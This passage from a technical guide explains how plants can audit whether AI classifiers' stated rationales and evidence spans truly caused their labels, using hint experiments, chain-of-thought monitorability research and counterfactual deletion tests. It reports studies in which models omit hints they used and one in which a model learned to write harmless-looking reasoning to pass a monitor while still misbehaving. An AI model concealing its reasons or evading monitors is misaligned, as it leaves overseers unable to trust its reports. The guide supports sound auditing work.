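| Baidu | ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75% | 63% |
| AI2 | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 72% | 81% |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67% | 61% |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B | 67% | 56% |
| ByteDance | Seed-1.6-Flash | 37% | 40% |

Faithfulness rankings depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the second method but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge. The number of parameters a model uses explained almost none of the differences in faithfulness, so a plant can't choose a faithful model by size.

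The rate of acknowledgement also depended on the type of hint. Chains of thought acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but a supposed earlier answer by the same model in only 35.5%. The lower rate is a concern for plants that put past classifications in the prompt, because "you labelled the last twelve P-204 entries as degradation" is a similar kind of cue.

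Young also compared a reasoning model's chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the mention, but a simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short. Either way, the `rationale` field in the P-204 record is part of the final answer, so a plant that uses a reasoning model and stores only that field discards the chain of thought, which is more informative.

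Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025. Their responses mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had very few trials. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. But when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the answer was yes 99.4% of the time.

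Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those where the model did not use the hint and had little reason to mention it. The original question is also still in the model's input when it answers the follow-up question, so it can find the hint then, whether or not the hint affected its first answer.

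A plant that instructs its classifier to report anything that might influence it could get unreliable disclosures and worse labels. In Mehta's main experiment, this instruction raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint to 100%, but in a control with no hints, 68.2% of responses still counted as reporting one. Some of these may be false alarms, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and might have counted "I notice no hints". The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models follow incorrect hints more often.

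Several of these studies tested DeepSeek-R1, with very different results. Its chain of thought mentioned the hint 39% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's, while Mehta found a mention in 32.3% of all trials. Barez and colleagues cite a fourth study, by Chua and Evans, that found 59%. Young attributes the higher rate than in Chen and colleagues' test to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Omissions were common in all four studies, but the figures don't measure how often a plant's own classifier will leave something important out of its rationale.

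### Four conditions for a faithful reason

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation of the model unless someone has checked it by other means. They don't expect it to describe every calculation. To be faithful, it has to name all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer. They divide this into four conditions, which the P-204 rationale, "A leaking shaft seal indicates wear", can be tested against. In the case where the label depended only on the tag, the results are:

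| Condition | What it requires | Result for P-204 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Altering a stated step alters the answer | Fails: the label stays the same even if the rationale says that a leaking seal does not indicate wear |
| Causal dependence | The answer rests on the stated reasoning and not on something else | Fails: changing the tag to P-311 can change the label, although the leak is the same |
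| Completeness | The reasoning discloses every critical cause | Fails: the rationale doesn't mention the tag |
| Soundness | The reasoning follows the relevant standards, such as logic or law | Doubtful: the coding manual also asks whether the leak persisted |

Soundness is the only condition a supervisor can judge by reading the record and the manual. The other three depend on what the model does when someone changes its text or its input.

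A rationale can also meet the first condition and still mislead. Suppose the tag makes the model write a pessimistic reason, and the reason then determines the label. Replacing the rationale with "Tightening a gland is a normal adjustment" would change the label to "routine work", so the rationale is causally relevant. But it is incomplete because it omits the tag that led the model to write it. A plant that tested its classifier only by editing rationales would miss the tag's influence.

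The fourth condition, soundness, is the weakest part of the argument. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly. Not requiring soundness is better for audits. If a model labels every leak as degradation and gives that rule in its rationale, the reasoning is unsound but the rationale is faithful, and an auditor can use it to find the mistake.

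Chains of thought can also contain errors that the answer doesn't share. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. Some other computation must have produced the 13. This is one of the few kinds of unfaithfulness that an auditor can find by reading the chain of thought, because the text contradicts itself.

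Researchers often rely on unchecked reasoning text. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, 14 did so.

### When written reasoning is informative

The best argument for reading a model's chain of thought is that the model sometimes needs it to reach an answer. A model has only a fixed number of layers for each token, so it may have to write out a long calculation, using each step as input for the next. The text is then part of the computation rather than a report written afterwards. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen on hard tasks and that faithfulness should be judged task by task.

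Hint experiments are a poor test of this argument, because copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning and a model can do it without mentioning the hint. It is much harder to carry out a plan with many steps while keeping all of them out of the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reach this conclusion in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which Barez and colleagues cite.

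*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) summarises a study by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, which found that a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning when the problem requires a lot of computation or the model was trained specifically for reasoning. Large models without that training often answered without relying on the reasoning they wrote.

A model's chain of thought can also be useful when it's incomplete, because a monitor needs only one revealing sentence to detect misbehaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several AI companies, acknowledges that a monitor that reads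 chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, but recommends using one alongside other safety methods.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only a system's actions. They also found that longer chains were typically easier to monitor, while Chen and colleagues found that the unfaithful chains were longer. These findings can both hold because the studies measured different things, and a long chain can leave out a hint and still reveal plenty about the rest of the work. Guan and colleagues also found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but this takes more computation.

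According to a later post on the forum LessWrong, researchers often have to use rules of thumb to decide whether misbehaviour took place, and mistakes in those decisions make these estimates of monitorability less reliable.

A rationale can help a supervisor check whether a label is right even if it doesn't describe how the model chose that label. Barez and colleagues describe a version of this view in which a doctor gets a textbook argument for a diagnosis that the model reached by copying similar cases. The doctor can still check the argument against the patient. Similarly, the sentence about the leaking seal reminds the supervisor to consider wear. This is a good reason to show rationales to supervisors, but an auditor who wants to know how the classifier will treat the next pump still needs to know what produced the label.

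People also give unfaithful accounts of their decisions, but Barez and colleagues argue that investigators can check those accounts against other evidence, such as official documents, while users often accept a model's chain of thought without any such check. Auditors already look for such evidence rather than rely on someone's answer alone.

Reasoning text that is informative now may not stay that way. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this monitorability as fragile and says technical and commercial pressures could eliminate it. A plant can control one risk, which is training a model to produce reasoning that reviewers approve. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor.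 The model learned to write harmless reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A plant that fine-tunes its classifier on rationales approved by supervisors could make the same mistake on a smaller scale, by teaching the model to write rationales that supervisors like.

### What this means for short classifications

The argument from necessity gives little support to the P-204 rationale, because a capable model can usually choose one of nine labels for an eight-word entry without writing anything first. The task is closer to Lanham and colleagues' school science questions than to their algebra problems.

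Other entries in the same log may require calculation. Suppose an operator writes on a Thursday, "F-12 pressure drop 0.8 bar, was 0.5 on Monday, limit 1.2", and the manual counts a filter as degraded if it will reach its limit within five days. The pressure drop has risen by 0.3 bar in three days, or 0.1 a day, so the remaining 0.4 bar will take four days. If the model writes out these steps, they are more likely to have determined the label, and a reviewer can check each number. Ordinary code could do this calculation more reliably once the model had extracted the three values.

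A plant can measure how much its classifier depends on the rationale by adapting Lanham and colleagues' test. In an invented example, it runs 500 past entries twice, once normally and once with the rationale field left empty. The label differs for 30 entries. Some labels would have changed anyway, so the plant also repeats the normal run and finds 12 differences. The rationale therefore seems to affect about 18 labels in 500, or 3.6%. For most of the rest, the model reaches the same label without writing a reason. That doesn't completely rule out that the rationale affected the label in the original run, because a model can reach the same answer in several ways.

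The plant should repeat this after every change of model, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This year's classifier may need written steps for a calculation like the one for F-12, but its successor may not, even if both write the same working.

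### Reading the internal states

Researchers can try to read the model's internal states directly instead of relying on its text. One tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how the state at a given layer will affect the words the model writes later, and expresses the result as a list of words. If it worked perfectly on P-204, it might show terms about bearings becoming active at the tag, before the model had written anything about the seal.

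*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this lens in a detector called VERITAS. The detector uses examples of reasoning labelled faithful or unfaithful to find which words the lens associates with each kind, at which layer and at which stage of the text. A simple classifier then uses these patterns to classify new examples.

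The researchers ran the detector on two small open models. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy was 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful examples recognised as faithful and the share of unfaithful ones recognised as unfaithful, so guessing gives 0.5. The best competing method scored 0.655 and 0.644. Small language models that judged only the written text averaged about 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Plants should therefore be wary of having a small model judge which rationales are faithful by reading them.

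VERITAS often measures how a second model processes a chain of thought, rather than the computation that originally produced it. Wang and colleagues fed the chains of thought to the two small models and read their internal states, but other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written many of those texts. In four of the five datasets, the labels came from expert annotators, whose judgement of faithfulness is also open to question. Wang and colleagues say that results like theirs should serve as diagnostic tools and not as ground truth.

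A detector this accurate could help an auditor choose which records to test, but couldn't establish whether any single rationale is faithful. Suppose 40 of 200 rationales are unfaithful and the detector correctly classifies 75% of both the faithful and the unfaithful ones. It flags 30 of the unfaithful rationales and 40 of the 160 faithful ones, so more than half of the 70 flags are wrong. It also misses the other ten unfaithful rationales. Testing the 70 flagged records by experiment would still find unfaithful rationales at about twice the rate of testing records at random.

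The tools are improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that filters out noisy readings and more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses. They ask readers to treat it as they would a preliminary result shared at a lab meeting.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, and now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey also writes that the concern about declining monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal states directly. The AI Security Institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly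 understood. A plant that uses a closed model can't monitor its internal states itself, because that requires access to the model's weights.

### What an auditor can use today

No product yet lets an auditor check whether a rationale was faithful. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, says a future oversight system should be able to determine whether a chain of thought contributed to the answer or merely justified it. Until such a system exists, auditors can use rationales as leads and test the important ones.

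A rationale that mentions an improper influence is a good lead. If a rationale includes "P-204 has a history of bearing trouble", the auditor should check whether the tag affects labels. A rationale that doesn't mention the tag is much weaker evidence that the tag had no effect. Suppose the tag determines the label in 100 of 1,000 records, and the rationale mentions it in 40 of those 100 and in none of the others. Of the 960 rationales that don't mention the tag, 60 accompany labels that the tag determined. The absence of the tag from a rationale therefore lowers the probability that it determined the label only from 10% to about 6%.

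The auditor should ask for the raw output and, if the model wrote one, the full chain of thought. A plant may not be able to save that text when it uses a hosted model, but it can save all of it when it runs an open model on its own machines.

Follow-up questions take little effort and can also help. Guan and colleagues found that asking a model about its work and giving the new reasoning to the monitor improved monitorability. Because Mehta's models nearly always said yes, the auditor should also ask the same question about entries without the suspected cue. If the model says that the tag influenced it even when the entry contains no tag, its answers can't be used as evidence of what influenced it.

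The most useful approach is to turn the rationale into a prediction about other entries. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's description of itself as faithful if it is consistent with what the model does on other inputs. If a leaking shaft seal is the model's reason for "equipment degradation", then "P-311 seal weeping, gland tightened, watch next shift" should get that label, and "P-204 repainted" shouldn't. Running the classifier on both entries could contradict the rationale, but two matching results wouldn't confirm it.

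If nobody has tested whether the stated reason affected the label, the auditor can still report that the model output this reason before the label and that its effect on the label is untested.

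## Testing an explanation against the model's behaviour

An auditor can test an evidence span by changing the entry and running the classifier again. If "seal weeping" led the model to label the P-204 entry "equipment degradation", those two words alone should produce the same label, and removing them should change or weaken it. The planted-hint experiments similarly added a hint to the input and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it.

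### Sufficiency, necessity and counterfactual tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that cite evidence, turned these predictions into formulas. Let x be the whole input, e the cited evidence and x∖e the input without it. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original label, then:

sufficiency drop = p(x) − p(e)

necessity drop = p(x) − p(x∖e)

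If the explanation is faithful, the sufficiency drop should be close to zero, because the evidence alone supports the label about as strongly as the whole input does. The necessity drop, which DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness, should be large.

Suppose the plant tests the P-204 record and gets these results:

| Input | Probability of "equipment degradation" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The whole entry | 0.91 | |
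| "seal weeping" | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| "P-204, gland tightened, watch next shift" | 0.89 | 0.02 |

The span fails both tests. The quoted words give the label little support on their own, and removing them makes almost no difference.

A counterfactual test checks a claim such as "if the tag were P-311, the label would be different". The software changes the tag, reruns the classifier and compares the labels. The flip rate is the share of these changes, over many records, that alter the label.

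Every run needs the same model, instructions, schema and settings as the original, and each should be a separate request. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) stress in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that an earlier prediction left in the conversation can bias the new one. The plant should also rerun the unchanged entries, since about 1% of the runs in the replay of 200 entries gave a different label with no edit. If the supplier doesn't return token probabilities, the plant can only count label changes and will miss weaker effects, such as a fall in the label's probability from 0.91 to 0.55 that leaves the label unchanged.

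### The Modbus study

Kong and colleagues ran all three tests on their Modbus classifier. Each message has six codes, which give its direction, command, device, length, the time since the previous message and any error. One call to GPT-4o labels the message "normal" or "critical". A second call returns the codes that support the label and a suggested change to one code that should reverse it.

| Check | Share of cases |
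|---|---|
| The cited codes appear in the message | 100% |
| The label stays when only the cited codes remain | 95.64% |
| The label changes when the cited codes are gone | 73.15% |
| The same, for critical labels | 95.27% |
| The same, for normal labels | 44.19% |
| The label changes after the suggested edit | 23.43% |

Checking that the cited codes literally appear in the message is the weakest test because it doesn't involve the classifier. A program that cited random codes from the message, or the whole message every time, would also score 100%. In the study, GPT-4o cited every high-risk code in the messages it had labelled critical. But the second call required it to copy such codes, so this result mainly shows that it followed its instructions.

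The 95.64% result means that the cited codes were usually enough to produce the label without lowering the model's stated confidence. Kong and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen codes, so the result doesn't show that the cited codes were better than others. With only two possible labels, many fragments of a message might produce the original label. Citing more codes also makes the test easier to pass.

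The 95.27% is the strongest result in the study. When GPT-4o called a message critical, the codes it cited nearly always included something the label depended on. The lower figure for normal labels may not mean the citations were worse, because a message is normal when it contains no warning signs, and removing a few harmless codes leaves others that are just as harmless. Some of the normal labels that changed may have done so only because the message looked malformed without its command code, and the instructions treat malformed commands as critical.

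The overall figure of 73.15% depends on the mix of labels. The study doesn't give the number of cases audited, but the percentages for keeping and removing codes fit 298 cases, of which 169 were critical and 129 normal. On a network where 5% of messages were critical, the same rates for critical and normal messages would give an overall figure of about 47%. A plant should therefore report necessity results separately for each label.

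Removing codes also lowered the model's stated confidence, by an average of 0.084 for one code, 0.148 for two and 0.200 for three. This only weakly supports the citations, since removing more of any message is likely to lower a model's confidence. The confidence scores were also uncalibrated.

When the suggested edit changed the label, it showed that this code mattered in that message. If an edit leaves the label unchanged, the cited evidence may still have mattered, because the edit may have been too small or another code may have been enough to keep the label.

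Other models are also poor at finding the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues asked seven models to predict outcomes such as a person's income from age and education, and then to propose a change that would reverse the prediction. The proposals nearly always worked but changed much more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average success on the income task fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Kong and colleagues' limit of one code restricts the size of the change in a similar way.

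Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and pairs of sentences, and found that the flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When they asked the models to name the key evidence before editing it, the edits matched the evidence people had marked more closely but reversed the label less often. A plant that chose its prompt by how sensible the edits looked could therefore end up with less faithful explanations.

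### Comparing the evidence with random words

DeYoung and colleagues included a random baseline, which the Modbus study lacks. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the label's probability by 0.187 on average, while removing random words lowered it by 0.058, so nearly a third of LIME's apparent effect would have occurred with any words.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this comparison for each input. They first calculate how much of the label's support the evidence retains, where p(∅) is the probability of the label when the input is empty:

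share retained = [p(e) − p(∅)] / [p(x) − p(∅)]

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only the cited words, "gorgeous seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The cited words therefore retain 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%, of the support. The software repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the cited words retain more support than 46 of these sets, their win rate is 92%.

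The pump entry has eight words, which form only 28 pairs, so the plant can compare "seal weeping" with all the others. If the label depends on the tag "P-204", the seven pairs that contain the tag will support the label better than "seal weeping" does, and "seal weeping" will rank eighth at best.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, English task and attribution method, the highlighted words did worse than random ones. They also found no detectable link between how faithful the highlights were and how well they matched the words people had marked. This is another reason not to accept a reviewer's approval as a test of faithfulness.

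### Inputs that become unnatural

Removing words or codes can produce an input that the model would never receive in practice, such as a Modbus message without a command. If the label changes, it may be because the removed words or codes were evidence for it, or only because the remaining input is unusual.

One remedy is to replace the words instead of deleting them. For the necessity test on P-204, the plant could use "P-204 seal checked, gland tightened, watch next shift", which reads like a normal entry. But the new words have their own meaning, and "seal checked" might push the model towards "routine work". The plant should therefore try both deletion and replacement and compare the results.

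The choice of test method can reverse the result. In the film example, Basu and Chakraborty also replaced the words outside the evidence with words from other reviews, and the win rate fell from 92% with deletion to 68% with replacement. For one Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, which is worse than random. A Qwen model on the same task scored 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement, so its explanations are much better supported.

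Researchers have also tried changing the model or filling the gap more carefully. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several of these methods. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. ROAD fills the gap with plausible content, because the shape of a removed area can itself reveal the class. F-Fidelity, according to Basu and Chakraborty, fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. They point out that an auditor wants to know about the model the plant uses, and retraining or fine-tuning produces a different one.

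Unnatural inputs also make the tests easy to cheat. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how a model can be made to treat altered inputs differently from complete ones, which inflates the scores without changing its ordinary predictions. On a set of questions about medical trials, the necessity score of randomly chosen evidence rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's performance stayed the same. An auditor who relies on a supplier's test should therefore repeat part of it with replacements that the supplier hasn't seen.

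### Deletion and insertion curves for images

A heat map ranks all the pixels of a photograph, so the test can remove them gradually:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image and store the probability of its label.
2. Remove the pixels that the heat map ranks highest, for example the top 5%, by replacing them with a fill such as black.
3. Run the classifier again and store the new probability.
4. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels are left.
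5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

With n equal steps, and p(k) as the probability after step k, the area is approximately:

area = (1/n) × [½p(0) + p(1) + … + p(n−1) + ½p(n)]

Suppose a weld camera labels a photograph "crack", and the plant tests two heat maps in four steps:

| Pixels removed | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
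| 25% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Map A has the better deletion score because the probability falls as soon as its top pixels are removed. An insertion curve instead starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Some researchers combine the two scores by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does.

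### The wafer-inspection study

Jia and colleagues applied these curves to wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer have failed. They trained four networks to recognise nine classes, such as a scratch or a ring of failures at the edge, and trained each three times from different random starting points. For each network, they scored heat maps of 594 images in total, removing pixels in 20 steps.

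When they replaced pixels with zero, a vision transformer with attention rollout had an average deletion score of 0.211. The three networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. Further tests used one training run of each network:

| Network and method | Zeroed, average of three runs | Zeroed, one run | Random pixel order | Blurred | RISE map, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
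| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

For a plant, the most useful comparison is with removing pixels in random order. On ResNet18 and DenseNet121, removing them in Grad-CAM's order was no better than removing them at random. The ResNet18 maps highlighted nearly the same area in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Such a map can score well for stability because it hardly changes when the image does.

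The difference in scores came mostly from the explanation methods. When Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on the vision transformer, its score worsened to 0.492, about the same as the other networks' scores. With RISE, all four networks scored about 0.1. RISE has an advantage in this test because it builds its maps by blanking out parts of the image, much as the test does.

The ranking changed when the researchers blurred the pixels. ResNet18 now had the best score, and the vision transformer's score went from 0.221 to 0.693, although its heat maps were the same. According to the researchers, the network can sometimes still recognise a small cluster of failed chips after it is blurred, so a heat map that marks the cluster precisely gets a worse score.

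The results didn't carry over to a second set of images either. On photographs of manufactured objects such as carpets and transistors, RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938, and Grad-CAM beat it on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. The vision transformer's own maps had the worst deletion score of the native methods, 0.770, but overlapped most with the defects. An engineer who checked only that overlap would have preferred the transformer's maps. This part of the study used only one training run and 200 defective images, so it is stronger evidence that results can vary between image sets than that any one method is best.

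A deletion score of 0.21 means little without details of the network, explanation method, fill, number of steps and images used in the test. An auditor should also ask for the score of a random deletion order on the same images. For a weld camera, the plant could run the test twice, filling the deleted areas first with a blur and then with patches from sound welds. If a heat map clearly beats the random order with only one of these fills, the record should give both results.

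### Whether a cited document influenced the answer

Some classifiers search a coding manual or maintenance history before choosing a label, and then cite a passage. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, test such citations by removing one retrieved document at a time and running the model again. They measure how much the answer's wording and its citations change, each from 0 to 1:

influence = 0.8 × change in wording + 0.2 × change in citations

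Each document then gets one of four verdicts:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

Here, "hallucinated citation" means only that removing the cited document made little difference. The term is misleading because the document exists and may well support the answer.

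In their worked example, a small model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the two right documents out of ten. One counted as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. Seven documents that the model hadn't cited counted as influential.

This example is weak evidence that uncited documents often shape answers, because it is the only one for which Faizan and Alharthi report influence. They switched the test off for their full set of 7,405 questions because it needs about 11 runs per question. The threshold for counting a document as influential is normally the median influence of the ten documents, so about half of them qualify by design. The average influence was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the wording of the answer. The question had a yes-or-no answer, so much of that change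 was probably rephrasing.

The full run shows that correct citations are not the same as correct answers. The model's citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the documents people had marked as necessary, but only 53.53% of its answers were right.

A plant can apply the idea more easily than Faizan and Alharthi could, because it only has to check whether a label changes. If the classifier cites the manual's rule on gland adjustments, the software removes that passage, reruns the classifier and compares the labels. A different label shows that the passage mattered. An unchanged label is harder to interpret, because the search may also have returned an old edition of the manual with the same rule.

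### Redundant cues

Two cues in the same input can each be enough for the label. When a Modbus device reports an error, it adds 128 to the number of the command and also sends an error code. A failed command 1 therefore arrives with the codes `FC:129` and, for example, `EX:2`. Suppose either one makes the classifier label the message "critical":

| Warning codes left in the message | Label |
|---|---|
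| `FC:129` and `EX:2` | Critical |
| `FC:129` | Critical |
| `EX:2` | Critical |
| Neither | Normal |

Removing either `FC:129` or `EX:2` alone changes nothing, so an auditor who removed one code at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although each is a real reason for the label. Removing both reveals their effect. Shapley values would too, giving each code half the credit.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises the same problem for written reasoning. If a model can reach its answer by several routes, removing one step has no effect, so reasoning that the model uses can look decorative. Testing whether each step alone is enough for the answer helps to distinguish used steps from decorative ones. Repeated text can also make a passage seem more important than it is. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that some attribution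 methods give duplicated passages too much credit, because each copy is one more thing to remove.

Cues can also work only in combination. If a classifier treats a message as critical only when it contains a write command and arrives unusually fast, removing either cue changes the label, but neither is enough alone. The sufficiency and necessity tests are therefore most informative together:

| Label with only the evidence | Label without the evidence | Likely interpretation |
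|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The evidence is enough, and nothing else in the input replaces it |
| Same | Same | Another cue is also enough, or the model gives this label by default |
| Different | Different | The evidence works only with something else in the input |
| Different | Same | The label depends on something else |

The P-204 record belongs in the bottom row. For a record in the second row, the auditor can run the model on an empty input. If the model returns the same label, that label is probably its default.

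With six codes, the plant can test every combination, which takes 64 runs per message. At the prices in the Modbus study, testing 300 messages this way would cost about $8 to $27. A long log entry has too many words to test every combination, so the plant should remove words in meaningful groups, such as all equipment tags, all symptoms or all repairs.

### Setting acceptance criteria before the test

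Someone who chooses the removal method, fill, tolerance and sample after seeing the results can make most explanations look good. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows how to avoid this. The study fixed its questions, analyses and interpretations in a dated, version-controlled plan before running any model on a test item. It reported all the planned tests and marked the two models added later.

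No rule or standard covered here sets a pass mark for faithfulness, so the plant has to choose its own. A plan for evidence spans in shift-log entries might contain these criteria:

| Test | Criterion for each category |
|---|---|
| Run the unchanged entry again | At most 2% of labels change |
| Look for the quoted words in the entry | All are present |
| Keep only the quoted words | At least 90% of labels stay the same |
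| Remove the quoted words | At least 70% of labels change |
| Compare with random words of the same number | The quoted words win at least 80% of the time |

An explanation should meet the criteria with both deletion and replacement. The 70% criterion suits labels that depend on something being present, such as "safety event". For "routine work", which often depends on nothing being wrong, the plant should set a lower figure or rely on the other tests. The plant can also set looser criteria if supervisors use the spans only to find the relevant words quickly, and stricter ones if it presents the spans to auditors as the cause of the label.

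The sample needs enough examples of each category. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) removed parts of the input to see which ones a model needed to classify citations in scientific papers. One of its test sets had only 139 examples, with fewer than ten in some categories, and several apparent differences were not statistically significant. A random sample of 300 shift-log entries would have the same weakness if 2% of entries were safety events, because it would contain only about six of them.

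With 100 entries in a category and a true rate of 70%, the result will usually fall between 61% and 79%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is at least 70%, the plant should therefore require about 80 label changes in 100 entries, or about 300 in 400. If a category has fewer than 100 entries in a year, the plant should test them all.

Testing 100 entries in each of the eight categories is affordable. With two removal methods and 20 random comparisons for each method, each entry needs 45 runs, for a total of 36,000. These runs would cost between $15 and $51 at the prices in the Modbus study, though longer prompts would cost more.

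These rates describe a category, so they can't settle a dispute about one record. If 95% of the explanations in a category pass, the disputed one may be among the other 5%. The auditor can test that record directly with a few runs, as long as the model is still available.

The plant should store the test like any other record. Here is an invented result for one category:

```json
{
  "test_id": "XT-26-007",
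  "plan": "XTP-26-02, version 1.0",
  "plan_fixed": "2026-11-02",
  "test_dates": "2026-11-09/2026-11-11",
  "model": "supplier-model-2025-10",
  "instructions_version": "14",
  "schema_version": "2.3",
  "category": "equipment_degradation",
  "sample": {"size": 100, "method": "random", "seed": 4471},
  "unchanged_entry_label_changed": 1,
  "delete": {"kept_label_same": 71, "removed_label_changed": 38, "random_win_rate": 0.57},
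  "replace": {"kept_label_same": 68, "removed_label_changed": 33, "random_win_rate": 0.54},
  "result": "failed",
  "action": "stop_presenting_spans_as_causes; test_equipment_tags"
}
```

The labels in this sample may still be correct despite the failure. A pass wouldn't have shown that the model reasons well, because a model may faithfully rely on a misleading pattern, as Basu and Chakraborty warn.

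The plant should repeat the test after any change to the model, the instructions or the schema, and before a supplier retires the model. It should also keep every altered input with its output, including the failures, so an auditor can check which words the software removed and what the model returned without them.

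## Human review and the record it leaves

A supervisor accepted the P-204 label at 07:10, about an hour and a half after the operator wrote the entry. How much that acceptance adds as evidence depends on what the supervisor did first. Under the coding manual, the right label depends on whether the leak persisted, which is unclear from the operator's sentence. If the supervisor phoned the pump house to ask, the sign-off is new evidence about the label, because the supervisor had information the model lacked. If the supervisor read only the entry, the label and the model's reason, the sign-off is a second opinion on the same eight words. If the supervisor clicked "accept" without reading, the sign-off shows only that someone used that login at 07:10.

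Even a careless approval establishes who is accountable for the label. But *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making people accountable for AI systems, distinguishes "ceremonial" sign-off from "substantive" review, in which someone questions the evidence. It warns that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the AI writes fluently, as language models nearly always do.

### The Purolea warning letter

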